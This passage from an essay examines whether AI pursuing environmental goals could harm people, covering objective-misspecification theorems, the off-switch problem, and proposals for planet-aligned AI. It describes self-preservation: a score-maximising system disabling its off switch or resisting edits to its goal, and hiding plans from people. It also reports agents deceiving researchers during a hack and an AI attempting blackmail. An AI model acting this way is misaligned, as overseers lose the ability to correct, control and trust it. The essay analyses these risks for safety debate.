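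Their first theorem covers the case in which the world settles into a final state. Every attribute the objective left out is then at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the objective includes. That would increase its score, so the state would not be final.

The second theorem gives the condition under which reaching a minimum is a disaster. For any level of utility, however low, the robot will eventually push people's utility to that level or below if the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every objective with an omission if and only if, for any given level of utility, the set of possible worlds at least that good is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible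 or bad.

Diminishing returns are enough to create this condition, given some technical assumptions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ),

which is how much utility people gain for each unit of resources spent on that attribute. If it shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, then trade-offs that start out worthwhile eventually stop being so. Removing the last few parts per million of carbon dioxide may do little good, for example, while each further hectare taken from farming costs more in food.

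Their own example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The objective mentions only revenue and quality. Suppose that these two start at 1 and the others at 7, that nothing can fall below zero, and that the system treats the attributes in each pair equally:

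| Stage | Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | System's score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system's score rises throughout. People become better off at first and reach the best outcome available to them halfway through. After that, every gain in the score makes them worse off, but anyone who judged the objective by its early results would have approved of it.

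The model seems to fit the climate. The number of living people can fall to zero, which is low enough for the model to apply, and land, energy and food compete for limited resources. Some measures help with carbon and also help people, as restoring grassland did in Baringo. This is consistent with the model, which allows for joint gains until the resources run out.

The objective fits the theorems less well, because they apply to a score that always rises with more of what it measures, such as "remove as much carbon as possible". "Return to 280 ppm" is a target that a system can reach, after which it gains nothing by going further. The mathematics therefore supports Russell's general worry better than it supports his best-known example. Pursuing a target can still cause harm, since the easiest way to reach it may be terrible, but the theorems don't show that it must.

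The proof also assumes that the robot follows one fixed objective forever. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can end up better off if the robot leaves the omitted attributes unchanged, or if it acts slowly and wastes nothing while people keep revising its objective. The second approach works only if the robot doesn't prevent the revisions.

### Why a goal could lead to resistance

Many AI researchers respond that people can always switch the machine off. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, thinks a superintelligent system would already have taken steps to prevent that. It would need only an objective and the ability to work out that it can't achieve that objective once it is off, even if it had no wish to stay alive.

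Suppose a system scores 60 points if it completes a plan and nothing if someone uses its off switch first, and there is a 30% chance that someone will. The plan is then worth 42 points on average. Disabling the switch raises that to 60, so a system that maximises its score will disable it unless doing so lowers its score by more than 18 points. The same reasoning applies to attempts to edit the objective, because a system with a new goal would score lower on the old one.

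A Berkeley group that included Russell analysed this choice formally. *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016) describes the analysis, in which a robot can either announce its plan, giving a person the chance to switch it off, or go ahead regardless. A robot with a fixed objective disables the switch, while one that is uncertain what people want has a reason to leave it alone. Russell bases his proposed remedy on this result.

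Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work helped create modern AI, thinks the same logic applies to power in general. He told MIT Sloan that an AI able to create its own subgoals would quickly realise that gaining more control would help it achieve almost any other goal.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and the psychologist Steven Pinker reject this argument. LeCun sees no reason for an AI to have an instinct for self-preservation unless someone builds one in. Pinker thinks such fears project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Russell, who quotes them both, replies that these drives follow as subgoals from whatever objective the machine has, so nobody has to build them in.

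Russell is right that a system needs no survival instinct to resist shutdown, but "whatever objective" is too broad. The system also has to plan far enough ahead for the shutdown to matter, represent the shutdown in its model of the world, and have some action that would prevent it. The cooling programs had no such action, and a learner with a low discount factor would give little weight to a distant shutdown. Resistance seems to follow from a goal combined with long-range planning and a free choice of actions. Developers are adding both abilities to agents to make them more useful.

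Pinker also expects the "culture of safety in advanced societies" to remove serious risks from AI. Russell answers that such a culture consists of people pointing out how things could fail, and that it didn't prevent Chernobyl or Fukushima. Those accidents show that a safety culture can fail, but not that it will fail with AI.

### Nature as the side effect

The argument also applies to goals that are not environmental. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect that training will give a superintelligent AI preferences nobody chose, and that the AI will use the Earth's matter and energy to satisfy them. In their scenario, waste heat from enough power stations and computers would make the planet uninhabitable, killing people and wildlife even if the AI did not aim to harm them.

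For a machine that calculates digits of pi, nature is, in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, one more attribute missing from the objective. The machine has no reason to spare a forest if it could use the land for computers. An environmental goal would give it at least some reason to keep the forest. That is little comfort, but an environmental goal isn't obviously more dangerous than others for a system this powerful. It differs from other goals because people cause the problem it is meant to solve, so harming them can be a means to the goal as well as a by-product.

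Russell sees an existing example in the fossil fuel industry. He told the NZ Herald that the industry resembles an AI system with a fixed objective of maximising profit, "and it has won". In his view, it has human parts but works as a machine that has outwitted everyone else. The comparison is loose, because companies have competitors and governments can tax carbon or pass laws that change what is profitable. But it does show that an organisation pursuing a goal that leaves out the environment can damage it, and that the people involved can carry on even when they understand the damage.

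### Wouldn't a clever machine know better?

The most natural objection is that a machine clever enough to fix the climate would understand that people don't want to die. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks any program smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal people gave it would also understand the trouble it was causing them.

Hinton accepts much of this. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports Hinton's version of the carbon dioxide example. In it, a moderately intelligent agent would conclude that the best way to cut carbon dioxide is to get rid of people. A "really smart" agent would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide in order to live in a better world, and that they probably didn't intend to be got rid of.

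Put that way, the dangerous case looks rather narrow, because it requires a machine able to defeat all of humanity but unable to understand an obvious point about a request. Almost any system that could do the first could surely do the second, so simple misunderstanding is a poor explanation of how the disaster would happen.

The reply is that a machine can understand a wish without being motivated to fulfil it. In the simulated house in Brussels, the controller's reward included an exact measure of the family's discomfort, but leaving the heating off scored best when that measure had too little weight, and a smarter controller would only have found that policy sooner.

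Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent a system is places almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants. Russell gives the example of a self-driving car, which doesn't start refusing to go to certain addresses as it becomes a better driver. He replies to Brooks that a machine may be well aware that its plan causes problems for people, but if its goal leaves those problems out, they are "none of its concern".

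Understanding what people want could even make matters worse. It can help a machine serve people or work against them, depending on its goal. A machine that knows people would object to its plan also knows that they would try to stop it, which gives it a reason to hide the plan until they can't.

This reply correctly shows that intelligence alone wouldn't keep a machine with a fixed objective from doing harm. But the orthogonality thesis is only a claim that a brilliant machine with a terrible goal is possible in principle, not that anyone is likely to build one. Brooks could accept the thesis and still think that the methods people actually use will produce machines that care about the obvious things. Whether they do depends on training, which general arguments about intelligence can't settle.

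### Goals in ordinary language

Russell wrote most of this about what he calls the standard model of AI, in which designers give a machine a fixed objective and it works out how to achieve it. A language-model agent doesn't fit this description very well, because it has to work out its goal by interpreting a request, partly from its knowledge of what people mean.

The model's training text weakens the premise about omissions. It gives the model something like the background knowledge that lets people manage with incomplete contracts, so nobody has to list "do not kill" or "do not reduce births".

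Russell is less reassured. In a 2023 interview with CNN, he said that nobody knows whether language models have internal goals, or what those goals might be. He thinks they would naturally end up with goals similar in kind to people's, because they learn to imitate text that people wrote for a purpose.

If so, the result could be good or bad, because human goals include kindness and a dislike of killing, but also staying alive, getting rich and telling other people what to do. LeCun's point that nobody would build in an instinct for self-preservation is weaker for these models than for the machines he had in mind, because a model could learn the drive from its training text without developers writing it into the objective.

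Ordinary language doesn't completely remove the old problem either. In *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, Walsh (2026) applies to prompts the story of the king whose touch turned his food to gold, and considers how a poorly thought-out prompt could lead an advanced AI to disaster. Prompts leave a lot open. "Restore the forest" doesn't specify what to do about the village inside it, and the training text helps much less with this than with murder, because people themselves disagree. A model that would never consider Russell's deadly plan might still choose the plantations in the table, as people with tree-planting targets have done. A language model is probably more likely to fail in this milder way.

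Developers also train these models with rewards, for example for completing tasks, which could bring back some of the single-mindedness that the human text had softened. Hinton thinks today's systems are already single-minded. According to Ma, he said that their main concern isn't human well-being but "to achieve whatever goal you give them".

### What agents could do in late 2026

Hinton could point to recent events. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in a coordinated attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their task was to work out how to exploit a software flaw. Ma relays Hinton's account that the agents learned to collaborate and conspired to deceive the human researchers about what they had done. In September, OpenAI disclosed further hacks, some of which happened after it had added safeguards. Ma also mentions cases in which an AI tried to blackmail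 a researcher who seemed to threaten its task.

These incidents make two of the premises much more plausible than they were when Russell wrote in 2019. The agents found actions that their developers hadn't planned for and had tried to prevent, so a wide search is no longer hypothetical. Agents also search widely in science. In the same month, Anthropic said that its Claude AI had helped to discover a new enzyme system with properties like those of the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The agents in the incidents also deceived the people in charge, which is a form of resistance to correction, though nobody had deliberately built them to resist.

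The incidents are weaker evidence for the rest of the argument. Exploiting a flaw means breaking into something, so the agents that broke into the wrong thing took too far a kind of action they had been told to take. An agent that harmed people while trying to clean a river would be better evidence for Russell's case. Attacking a software company also takes far less power than his examples require, which is enough to kill everyone or change the composition of the air despite resistance from people who would notice.

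In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, Kaplan discusses the rogue-agent incidents with Lehmann (2026) and still thinks the people who predict catastrophe are mistaken.

For a language-model agent, the premise about omissions most needs evidence, though in a changed form. Designers no longer have to write down everything that people value, but the model has to act on its understanding of those values even when doing so would lower its score. The claim about scale also needs evidence, but researchers can't test it directly, because nobody can safely give an agent the power to kill everyone and see how it pursues a carbon target. They can test smaller conflicts, such as whether an agent will drain a wetland to meet a target when nobody has told it not to.

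## The case for AI that serves the planet as well as people

An AI agent that reliably did what people wanted would still drain a wetland if they wanted the land and didn't much care what lived there. *Biospheric AI* (Korecki, 2024) raises this objection to Russell's proposal, under which a machine's "only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences". Korecki argues that a goal that covers only people may allow AI to harm animals and ecosystems, and eventually the people who depend on them.

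Other researchers also think the usual aim is too narrow, but they would change different things, from the rules companies follow to the AI's own objective.

### New rules for companies and governments

Gaffney, Luers and colleagues (2025), in *The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence*, worry that AI could harm the environment even when it works as its users intend. Factories that use it to cut waste can sell more cheaply, and people may then buy so much more that total emissions rise. An AI company that earns its money from advertising benefits from those extra sales. Making the AI better at following instructions would not change either effect.

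Their remedy is a principle they call Earth alignment: people should develop, deploy and use AI in ways that promote a stable planet "for the benefit of humankind". Strong alignment has three criteria, which apply over a system's whole life cycle:

- The system speeds up the shift to production and consumption within planetary boundaries, or at least doesn't obstruct it.
- Its developers and users ensure fair access to AI tools for sustainability and avoid concentrating power.
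- It supports social cohesion, trust and access to reliable information.

Gaffney and colleagues include criteria on power and trust because protecting the planet takes collective action, and societies with more trust find it easier to agree on limits.

Most of the change would be in governance. Governments would consider labelling an AI system "high risk" or "unacceptable risk" if it could foreseeably threaten the stability of the Earth system. The EU's AI Act already uses these labels, mainly for threats to people. Companies would have to report the effects of their business models as well as their electricity use, and investors would make Earth alignment a condition of funding.

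Earth alignment doesn't give a machine a number to maximise, so no optimiser could cause a disaster by pursuing it, but the idea is vague. Gaffney and colleagues place AI systems on a spectrum from strong alignment to strong misalignment but offer no way to measure where a system sits, and not obstructing sustainability is a low bar. The Exponential Roadmap Initiative's *New White Paper Calls on AI Hyperscalers to Align with Planetary Limits* (2026) describes a more specific follow-up, which Gaffney co-led. It calls on the companies that run the largest data centres to help clean energy grow faster than AI's demand for power, disclose their emissions and resource use, and favour applications that could cut emissions by billions of tonnes.

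### "Wicked" problems and a different kind of test

Pérez-Ortiz would change how people frame, test and deploy AI for planetary problems. She takes the word "wicked" from Rittel and Webber, who introduced it in 1973 to explain why scientific and engineering methods often fail in social policy. Her sorting of problems depends on whether people understand how a system behaves and whether they agree on the goal:

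| | People agree on the goal | People disagree about the goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Well understood** | Steering wind turbines | AI-assisted patrols against poachers |
| **Poorly understood** | Predicting how a restored coral reef will respond | AI-managed precision farming |

Ordinary AI methods work for the turbines, but precision farming is a fully wicked problem. Agribusiness sees efficiency in it, smallholders see displacement, and ecologists see lost biodiversity. Nobody knows what decades of it would do to soils or farm ownership. The AI's own actions also change the system, so the data it learned from gradually become less accurate.

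Pérez-Ortiz lists five ways in which AI fails on such problems:

- Technical misalignment: the methods assume a fixed goal and a future that resembles the past.
- Narrow framing of value: developers count efficiency or engagement as progress. An audit of Twitter/X found that users didn't prefer the political posts its ranking algorithm chose for them.
- Impact blind spots: a drone that reduces pesticide use passes its test in the field. But few smallholders can get one, so large farms gain ground, and with them the monocultures that depend on pesticides.
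- Risk amplification: efficiency can increase total use, as when driverless cars make people travel more, and one faulty model can fail everywhere at once.
- No shared direction: researchers choose problems with convenient data, such as satellite images, and neglect soil health.

Her example of anti-poaching patrols shows how an ecological goal can hurt people even without superintelligence. The designers expect better detection to reduce poaching and so let the animals recover. But the cameras also record local people, including those who hunt to eat. Poachers move elsewhere or turn more violent, rangers come under attack, and the attacks justify more force. Donors fund enforcement because its results are easy to count, which leaves less money for projects run by local communities. All of this could happen while the number of detected poachers rises.

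To catch this, Pérez-Ortiz would have designers first map the whole system and write down how they expect the AI's output to change it. They would compare the AI with simpler methods and with using no AI. They would show a Pareto frontier, the set of plans in which improving one goal means doing worse on another, instead of a single score. Once the AI was running, they would watch for warning signs agreed beforehand and withdraw it if those appeared. For the most wicked problems, AI would help people explore possible futures, and people would make the decisions.

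Pérez-Ortiz also claims that, in wicked domains, AI systems that developers optimise for efficiency or other narrow goals without considering wider feedbacks are more likely to worsen instability than to reduce it. She wants others to try to falsify this claim, and would accept evidence that planet-centred systems do no better as a refutation.

That test doesn't quite match the claim. If planet-centred systems did no better than narrow ones, her method would have failed, but narrow systems could still be doing more harm than good. Researchers would also have to decide which problems are wicked before seeing the results. Otherwise a defender could dismiss every success, such as the savings in data-centre cooling, by calling the problem tame. They would also need a way to measure instability, though she says wicked problems have no definitive measure of success. The claim is plausible, and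 the patrols are a good example of it, but nobody has tested it in the form she gives.

### Enough instead of as much as possible

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, go after the objective itself. They think an economy that pursues endless growth will train AI to pursue it too, and they would replace optimising with satisficing, which means meeting several minimum requirements at once without pushing any one of them to the extreme. An optimiser such as the restoration software CAPTAIN aims for the highest weighted total, but a satisficer accepts a plan only if every score reaches its own threshold:

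xᵢ ≥ tᵢ for every i

Suppose a tree plantation scores 100 for climate, 70 for food and 30 for wildlife, while a mixed plan scores 65 on each. An optimiser that weights the three equally picks the plantation, by 200 to 195. A satisficer that requires at least 60 on each rejects the plantation, because a high climate score can't make up for a low wildlife score.

O'Neill and colleagues take their thresholds from Raworth's doughnut, which combines a social foundation with planetary boundaries, and suggest it as the set of indicators that Earth alignment lacks. A single score would hide many of the trade-offs in their hypothetical scenario, where AI improves health and education but worsens employment and equality, and reduces pressure on land but increases emissions and water use.

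They find it harder to imagine disaster from an AI tasked with "getting us into the Doughnut" than from one that maximises GDP. That seems right, but the Doughnut's headline social figure is a share of the population, which improves if the people who fall short are no longer there. A plan that persuaded nearly everyone to have no children could eventually bring the few who remained inside both rings. Thresholds stop a machine from sacrificing food to cut carbon, but they don't by themselves require any particular number of people to exist, so someone would have to add that protection separately.

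O'Neill and colleagues partly close this gap with their other proposals, which would keep a machine from carrying out such a plan. They prefer specialised tools that people control to agents that act for themselves. They would also cap the resources AI uses, turn the core AI laboratories into not-for-profit bodies, and govern AI as a global commons. Much of this depends on their view that rich countries should stop pursuing growth, which many economists reject. People who don't share that view can still use the doughnut as a scorecard.

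### A rule against harming the biosphere

Korecki proposes the constraint that AI should not harm the biosphere, which he defines as all life on Earth and its mutual dependence. His first argument starts from the rule that AI should not harm humans. Harming the biosphere harms humans, just as damage to one organ eventually harms the others, so AI should not harm the biosphere. His second argument is that the biosphere may have moral rights of its own, in which case harming it is wrong regardless of the effect on people.

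The organ argument doesn't justify protecting as much of nature as he wants. Surgeons can remove an appendix without killing the patient, and an obscure beetle species could probably go extinct without people noticing. A rule based on harm to people therefore protects only the parts of nature whose loss would hurt them.

The argument from rights has the opposite problem. An AI might kill humans because they destroy the biosphere, an objection Korecki raises himself. He answers that humans are an integral part of the biosphere, so a ban on harming it also covers them. His own premises weaken this answer. He says that death is a normal part of nature's cycles, and that harm includes reducing the number of living beings that natural systems can support. Those systems might well support more living beings if there were fewer people.

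A better answer is to write the rule as a limit on what the AI itself does, such as "Do not harm the biosphere". This constraint gives the AI no reason to act against people. The rule becomes dangerous when someone turns it into a goal, such as "minimise all harm to the biosphere", because the AI then has a reason to stop everyone else from causing harm. Korecki mentions the flourishing of the biosphere as a possible goal but sets it aside, reasoning that people can recognise damage more easily than flourishing.

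He also thinks it misguided to optimise the biosphere while people understand it so poorly. He would rather use AI to understand nature, for instance by decoding sperm whale calls, and to represent ecosystems legally. Someone would still have to decide what the AI should argue for on an ecosystem's behalf.

### Does nature count for its own sake?

Philosophers distinguish instrumental value, which a thing has as a means to something else, from intrinsic value, which it has as an end in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* (2002) describes Richard Routley's test of the difference, in which the last person alive sets about destroying every other living thing. No human will suffer from this, so it is not wrong on a strictly anthropocentric view, which gives intrinsic value only to people. Many people feel that it is wrong, and Routley concluded that nature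 has intrinsic value too.

Gaffney and colleagues include the benefit of humankind in their definition, but add that the principle specifically values the state of the biosphere. O'Neill and colleagues treat planetary boundaries mainly as the limits within which everyone can have enough. Pérez-Ortiz extends moral concern to ecosystems and non-human life, but also describes them as conditions for human flourishing. Korecki allows either foundation, but settles for a human point of view that recognises its dependence on the rest of life. Stellinga, Blok and Korenhof take the clearest ecocentric position here, valuing living systems for their own sake. In *Bio-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, they say that human-centred AI overlooks the moral needs of nonhuman entities.

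The difference matters most when people no longer depend on nature. If people protect bees only because crops need them, a cheap pollinating robot would remove their reason to do so.

### Would intelligent machines need people?

James Lovelock hoped that people would be safe from machines because the machines would depend on living things. He proposed the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things together keep the Earth habitable. In his 2019 book *Novacene*, he predicted that machines able to design themselves would become thousands or millions of times more intelligent than people but would have no reason to go to war with us.

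Lovelock's main premise, as reported in Powell's *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says* (2019), is that neither people nor cyborgs could tolerate temperatures above about 50°C. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), Lovelock adds that the cyborgs will need people and "the whole organic world" to keep the planet cool, and concludes that "Gaia will keep the peace."

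Even if the machines need a cool planet, they don't necessarily need people. An NZ Herald article on the book gives Lovelock's comparison of a slate roof with a nearby conifer, which cools itself on a hot day by evaporating water. The conifer can do this without us, and at present people are warming the planet. In the Science Focus interview *James Lovelock*, he placed the human contribution on "the intelligence level" more than the metabolic one, but his machines would be far more intelligent than people.

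The machines might not need plants for long either, since Lovelock says they will need organic life "initially at least". According to Powell, he thought they might cool the Earth with huge mirrors and later replace living plants with electronic ones, after which oxygen levels would plummet. Lovelock expected that "organic Gaia will probably die" and that the machines wouldn't grieve for humans. A shared interest in a cool Earth would therefore protect people only for a while, which is roughly what he meant by hoping for a "peaceful retirement".

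*Ecocentrism and Biosphere Life Extension* offers a better reason to keep people. Astronomical processes will eventually destroy the biosphere, but a civilisation with enough technology might delay this, perhaps by several billion years. Even someone who gives human values no weight should therefore want industrial civilisation to survive. An AI with a short planning horizon would overlook this reason, which would also no longer apply to a machine that could protect the planet by itself.

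*Teach reality, not ethics* (2026) trains models on how people and the biosphere sustain each other and how AI depends on both. Korecki suggests making AI's dependence on the biosphere permanent by building an AI whose body works only while certain natural cycles do. Such an AI would have a reason to protect those cycles, but also to find another source of whatever they supply. The design would not make it protect people unless they were part of those cycles.

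### "Environmental fascism"

If dependence can't guarantee people's safety, an AI that serves the planet has to value people directly. Critics doubt that an ethics centred on ecosystems can do this. They usually target the land ethic of the American conservationist Aldo Leopold, who in 1949 judged actions by whether they protect "the integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community". He saw people as plain members of that community.

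*The land ethic*, Callicott's defence of Leopold, sets out the objections to Leopold's view. Conservationists shoot deer when there are too many for a forest, and more than six billion people threaten the biotic community much more than deer do. William Aiken concluded that the land ethic would make it our duty to eliminate 90% of our own numbers. Tom Regan called the view "environmental fascism" because it sacrifices individuals for the good of the whole. He included animals among those individuals, since he held that any creature with beliefs, desires and a sense of the future has a right to respectful treatment.

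The charge was fair against at least one version of the view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in 1980 Callicott held that only the biotic community had intrinsic value and that its members were merely useful to it. Peped's *Extract 1* records that he revised this under pressure from critics and now holds that both communities and individuals have intrinsic value.

This danger differs from that of an incomplete objective. Russell's carbon machine kills people because its objective leaves them out. A machine that followed the 1980 version would take people into account and calculate that the ecosystem as a whole does better with fewer of them, so a more accurate description of the ecosystem wouldn't protect them.

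Callicott replies that Leopold meant the land ethic as an addition to human ethics. Someone who becomes a citizen of a country still has duties to their family, and likewise our membership of the biotic community doesn't cancel human rights. He settles conflicts between duties with two principles:

- Duties from older and closer communities come before duties from newer and more impersonal ones.
- Duties that protect stronger interests come before duties that protect weaker ones, and this can reverse the first ranking.

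Parents should feed their own children first, but they shouldn't buy them luxuries while the neighbours' children go hungry. In the dispute over logging in the forests of the American Northwest, the loggers belong to our closer community, but they stand to lose jobs, for which they can be compensated. The spotted owl faces extinction, so Callicott sides with the owl. If saving the trees meant killing thousands of loggers, he would side with the loggers.

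These principles clearly rule out killing everyone to lower carbon dioxide, but they are less clear when the competing interests are more evenly matched. In another example, which Callicott takes from Sartre, a young Frenchman must choose between staying with his mother and fighting the Nazis. Callicott tells him to fight, although he may die and she will despair, because France's existence is at stake. If the survival of a whole such as France can outweigh that much, perhaps the survival of the last rainforest could outweigh some human lives. Callicott gives no scale for comparing such interests. A machine would need one, and whoever supplied it would face the same difficulty as the engineers who had to put a weight on comfort.

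Callicott also mentions a simpler ranking by one of his critics, Kristin Shrader-Frechette, that puts strong human rights first, then duties to the environment, then weaker human interests. It leads to the same conclusion about the loggers and would be easier to build into a machine. The rights would be constraints, so no amount of restored forest could justify violating one. People would still have to agree on which rights are strong, and a family's claim to stay on land needed for restoration could count as either a strong right or a weaker interest.

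The AI proposals differ in how well they protect people:

| Proposal | What it mainly changes | What excludes sacrificing people |
|---|---|---|
| Earth alignment (Gaffney and colleagues) | Governance | Human benefit is part of the definition |
| Planet-centred AI (Pérez-Ortiz) | Problem framing, evaluation and deployment | People make the hardest decisions and can withdraw the system |
| The doughnut (O'Neill and colleagues) | Objective, resource limits and ownership | Social minimums, and tools instead of agents |
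| Biospheric AI (Korecki) | A constraint on what AI does | A rule against harming humans, but only in one of its two versions |

Apart from Korecki's rule, most of these protections work by keeping people in charge, so they would do little if an agent escaped human control. Neither Gaffney and colleagues nor Pérez-Ortiz tried to solve that problem. Pérez-Ortiz says that AI safety research is concerned with whether a system behaves as intended, while her approach is about whether those intentions, carried out on a large scale, lead to a stable planet. An environmental agent would need to meet both conditions.

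### What a purely human goal would trade away

A developer might decide that all this is too risky and give machines only human goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a moderate version of this view enlightened anthropocentrism, which holds that all our duties towards the environment come from our duties to the people who live in it. Its supporters think this is enough to justify strong protection and may persuade more people than talk of intrinsic value. A machine that served human preferences would count those of everyone who loves whales or forests, so it wouldn't treat nature as worthless.

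A machine that maximises human preferences would have no reason to protect whatever people don't know or care about. The philosopher Holmes Rolston imagined collectors who wipe out a rare butterfly to raise the price of the specimens they already own. If the collectors gain and nobody else minds, the machine should help them, according to its objective.

Pérez-Ortiz makes the more practical objection that a human-centred system registers ecological damage only once it harms people, and by then the damage may be irreversible. Better forecasts of human harm would help, but for many ecosystems nobody can make them yet. A direct limit on ecological damage, such as a ban on draining a certain wetland, doesn't require such a forecast. Enlightened anthropocentrists could support the limit as a precaution without agreeing that the wetland matters for its own sake.

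## The case that the danger lies with whoever sets the goal

Every proposal for planet-friendly AI leaves somebody to decide what the machine should protect and who should bear the burden. Some researchers think the real danger lies in this decision. People with power can choose an environmental objective that suits them, and others can lose their land, their catch or their privacy when a machine pursues it exactly as intended. This can happen even if the machine accepts correction and isn't very clever.

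Russell also starts from an objective that leaves something out, but in his scenarios the designers suffocate along with everyone else, so they have a strong reason to correct the objective. Here the people who set the objective may lose nothing, and making the machine follow their wishes more faithfully wouldn't help the people who are harmed.

### Three kinds of power over a fishery

In *Power and Accountability in Reinforcement Learning Applications to Environmental Policy* (2022), Chapman, Scoville and colleagues examine what could happen if governments let reinforcement learning guide environmental decisions. They borrow the political theorist Steven Lukes's idea that power has three faces, and match each face to a part of the program that looks purely technical.

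One of their two main examples is a program that sets fishing quotas. Its only input is the size of the fish stock. At each step it picks a quota, and its reward is the amount of fish that boats then catch. It trains on a simulated stock, after which managers can enter the real stock size and get a quota.

| Kind of power | What it means | Where it appears in the fishery |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | Getting others to comply | Choosing total catch as the reward and enforcing the quota |
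| Agenda-setting | Controlling the context in which people decide | Settling which kinds of reward and simulation anyone considers |
| World-making | Shaping what people take for granted | Describing the sea as one number and a quota as the only possible action |

A small invented example shows how much these choices can settle. Suppose the stock, in tonnes, grows each year by

growth = 0.4 × stock × (1 − stock ÷ 1,000).

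Boats can take this growth every year without shrinking the stock. Growth peaks at 100 tonnes a year, when the stock is 500 tonnes, so a program that plans for the long term and counts only the catch will keep the stock there. A stock of 750 tonnes would leave 50% more fish for seals and seabirds, but it would reduce the yearly catch to 75 tonnes. The program isn't rewarded for making that trade, because its model of the sea contains no seals. Its reward is also the same whether one company's trawler catches the 100 tonnes or fifty village boats do.

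Chapman and colleagues point out that the designers could have described the fish as part of a larger ecosystem, or let the program close parts of the sea at certain times. Either change would lead to different advice, and so to different effects on the real sea. A climate projection also simplifies the world, but nobody has to list the permitted policies before making one.

World-making power seems the hardest of the three to contest. A fisher can object to a quota but may never learn that somebody ruled out seasonal closures before the program ran.

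The same applies to Strnad's simulated world, where the program picks from a short list of climate policies. A technology company that supplied such a program to governments would have a financial interest in which taxes and subsidies were on the list. Elected politicians would still make the final decision, but from options the company had drawn up. The high seas have no government to object, and *Promoting equity in the use of algorithms* warns that software for choosing conservation areas there could reinforce global inequalities of power unless people manage the process carefully.

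### Who answers for a bad quota?

Suppose the managers follow the program's advice and the fish stock collapses. Someone who sues the developer for negligence has to show that the harm was a foreseeable result of careless conduct. The developer can reply that the program kept learning from data and rewards the developer didn't control, so nobody could have foreseen what it would do. The program's methods also make it hard to tell which feature of the sea led to a particular quota. Chapman and colleagues worry that developers who escape blame this way will be free to build programs that serve their own interests.

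They want designers to consult the people who depend on a resource while the problem is still being defined, and to let those people audit the result. They also want open data and software, with records of how developers tuned the program. They want environmental lawyers to work out who is responsible. Open software may not help a fishing village much, since training such programs can cost more than outsiders can afford. The records would probably be more useful to the village than the code.

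All this was mostly a forecast in 2022. Chapman and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning was then more often proposed for environmental policy than used in it.

### The Green Leviathan

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2021) imagines this kind of power over the whole planet in *Green Leviathan or the Poetics of Political Liberty*, which asks whether AI can save the planet and whether people would have to give up their political freedom in return. Ritter (2022) recounts the book's opening story in a review, *Freedom in the Age of Climate Change*. An eco-terrorist leaves prison after twenty years and is delighted to find humanity and nature safe. But the beautiful green world is one big prison, in which smart technology achieved this safety by controlling and manipulating everyone's behaviour.

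Thomas Hobbes argued that life without a strong ruler is so brutal that people need an absolute authority, which he called Leviathan. Climate change seems to support a similar argument. If human survival is at stake and people won't restrain themselves, perhaps someone should restrain them. In *Freedom in the Anthropocene*, Coeckelbergh (2023) describes a version in which humanity can't cope with its freedom and hands its decisions to an AI. He compares this AI to Dostoyevsky's Grand Inquisitor, who thinks free will is a burden that the Church should lift from people.

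Such a ruler would have two main tools, coercion and nudging, and each threatens a different kind of freedom. Coercion, such as a ban on certain cars, reduces negative freedom, which is freedom from interference. Nudging makes a greener choice, such as meat-free food, easier without forbidding the alternatives, and recommendation software is very good at this. It leaves negative freedom intact but undermines positive freedom, or being one's own master, because it bypasses people's own reasoning. Coeckelbergh dislikes both tools but thinks some combination seems necessary, because climate change will get worse if people simply do what they want.

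He responds by redefining freedom, following Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, as what people are actually able to do with their lives, including living long, living with others and taking part in politics. A tax that helps keep a coastal town above water limits its residents' choices in one way but protects many more choices. A green dictatorship denies people freedom in this sense because nobody under it can take part in politics.

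That last ability matters most, because without it a ruler could justify almost any restriction by saying that it will make people's lives richer in the long run. Ritter doubts whether the rest of the plan is achievable, since it needs strong democratic institutions with global reach, and nobody knows whether these are politically possible.

Coeckelbergh calls his AI dictator scenario science fiction, useful mainly for showing the conflict between freedom and control. The scenario also leaves out the earlier decision to give a climate-governing machine its objective and the means to enforce it. The people who make that decision are the rulers unless the machine escapes their control, and calling the arrangement government by AI makes them harder to see.

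### A map of the world's farmland

Nobody has built a Green Leviathan, but researchers have calculated which of the world's farmland it would be best to turn back into nature. Strassburg, Iribarrem and colleagues (2020), in *Global priority areas for ecosystem restoration*, started with 2,870 million hectares that people have converted to crops or pasture. They divided the world into squares about five kilometres across and looked for the best places to restore, using linear programming. This conventional method finds the exact best answer to certain kinds of problem and learns nothing from data, but it is still an optimiser. Its objective was to maximise:

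Σ xᵢ × (w_s sᵢ + w_b bᵢ) ÷ cᵢ

Here xᵢ is how much of an ecosystem to restore in square i, sᵢ is the carbon this would store, bᵢ is the benefit to species and cᵢ is the cost. The weights w_s and w_b set the importance of carbon and species, and Strassburg and colleagues call choosing them a subjective decision for decision-makers. Every run had a limit on the total area. Another limit stopped the software from assigning a square more of an ecosystem than it originally held, so it couldn't plan trees for natural grassland.

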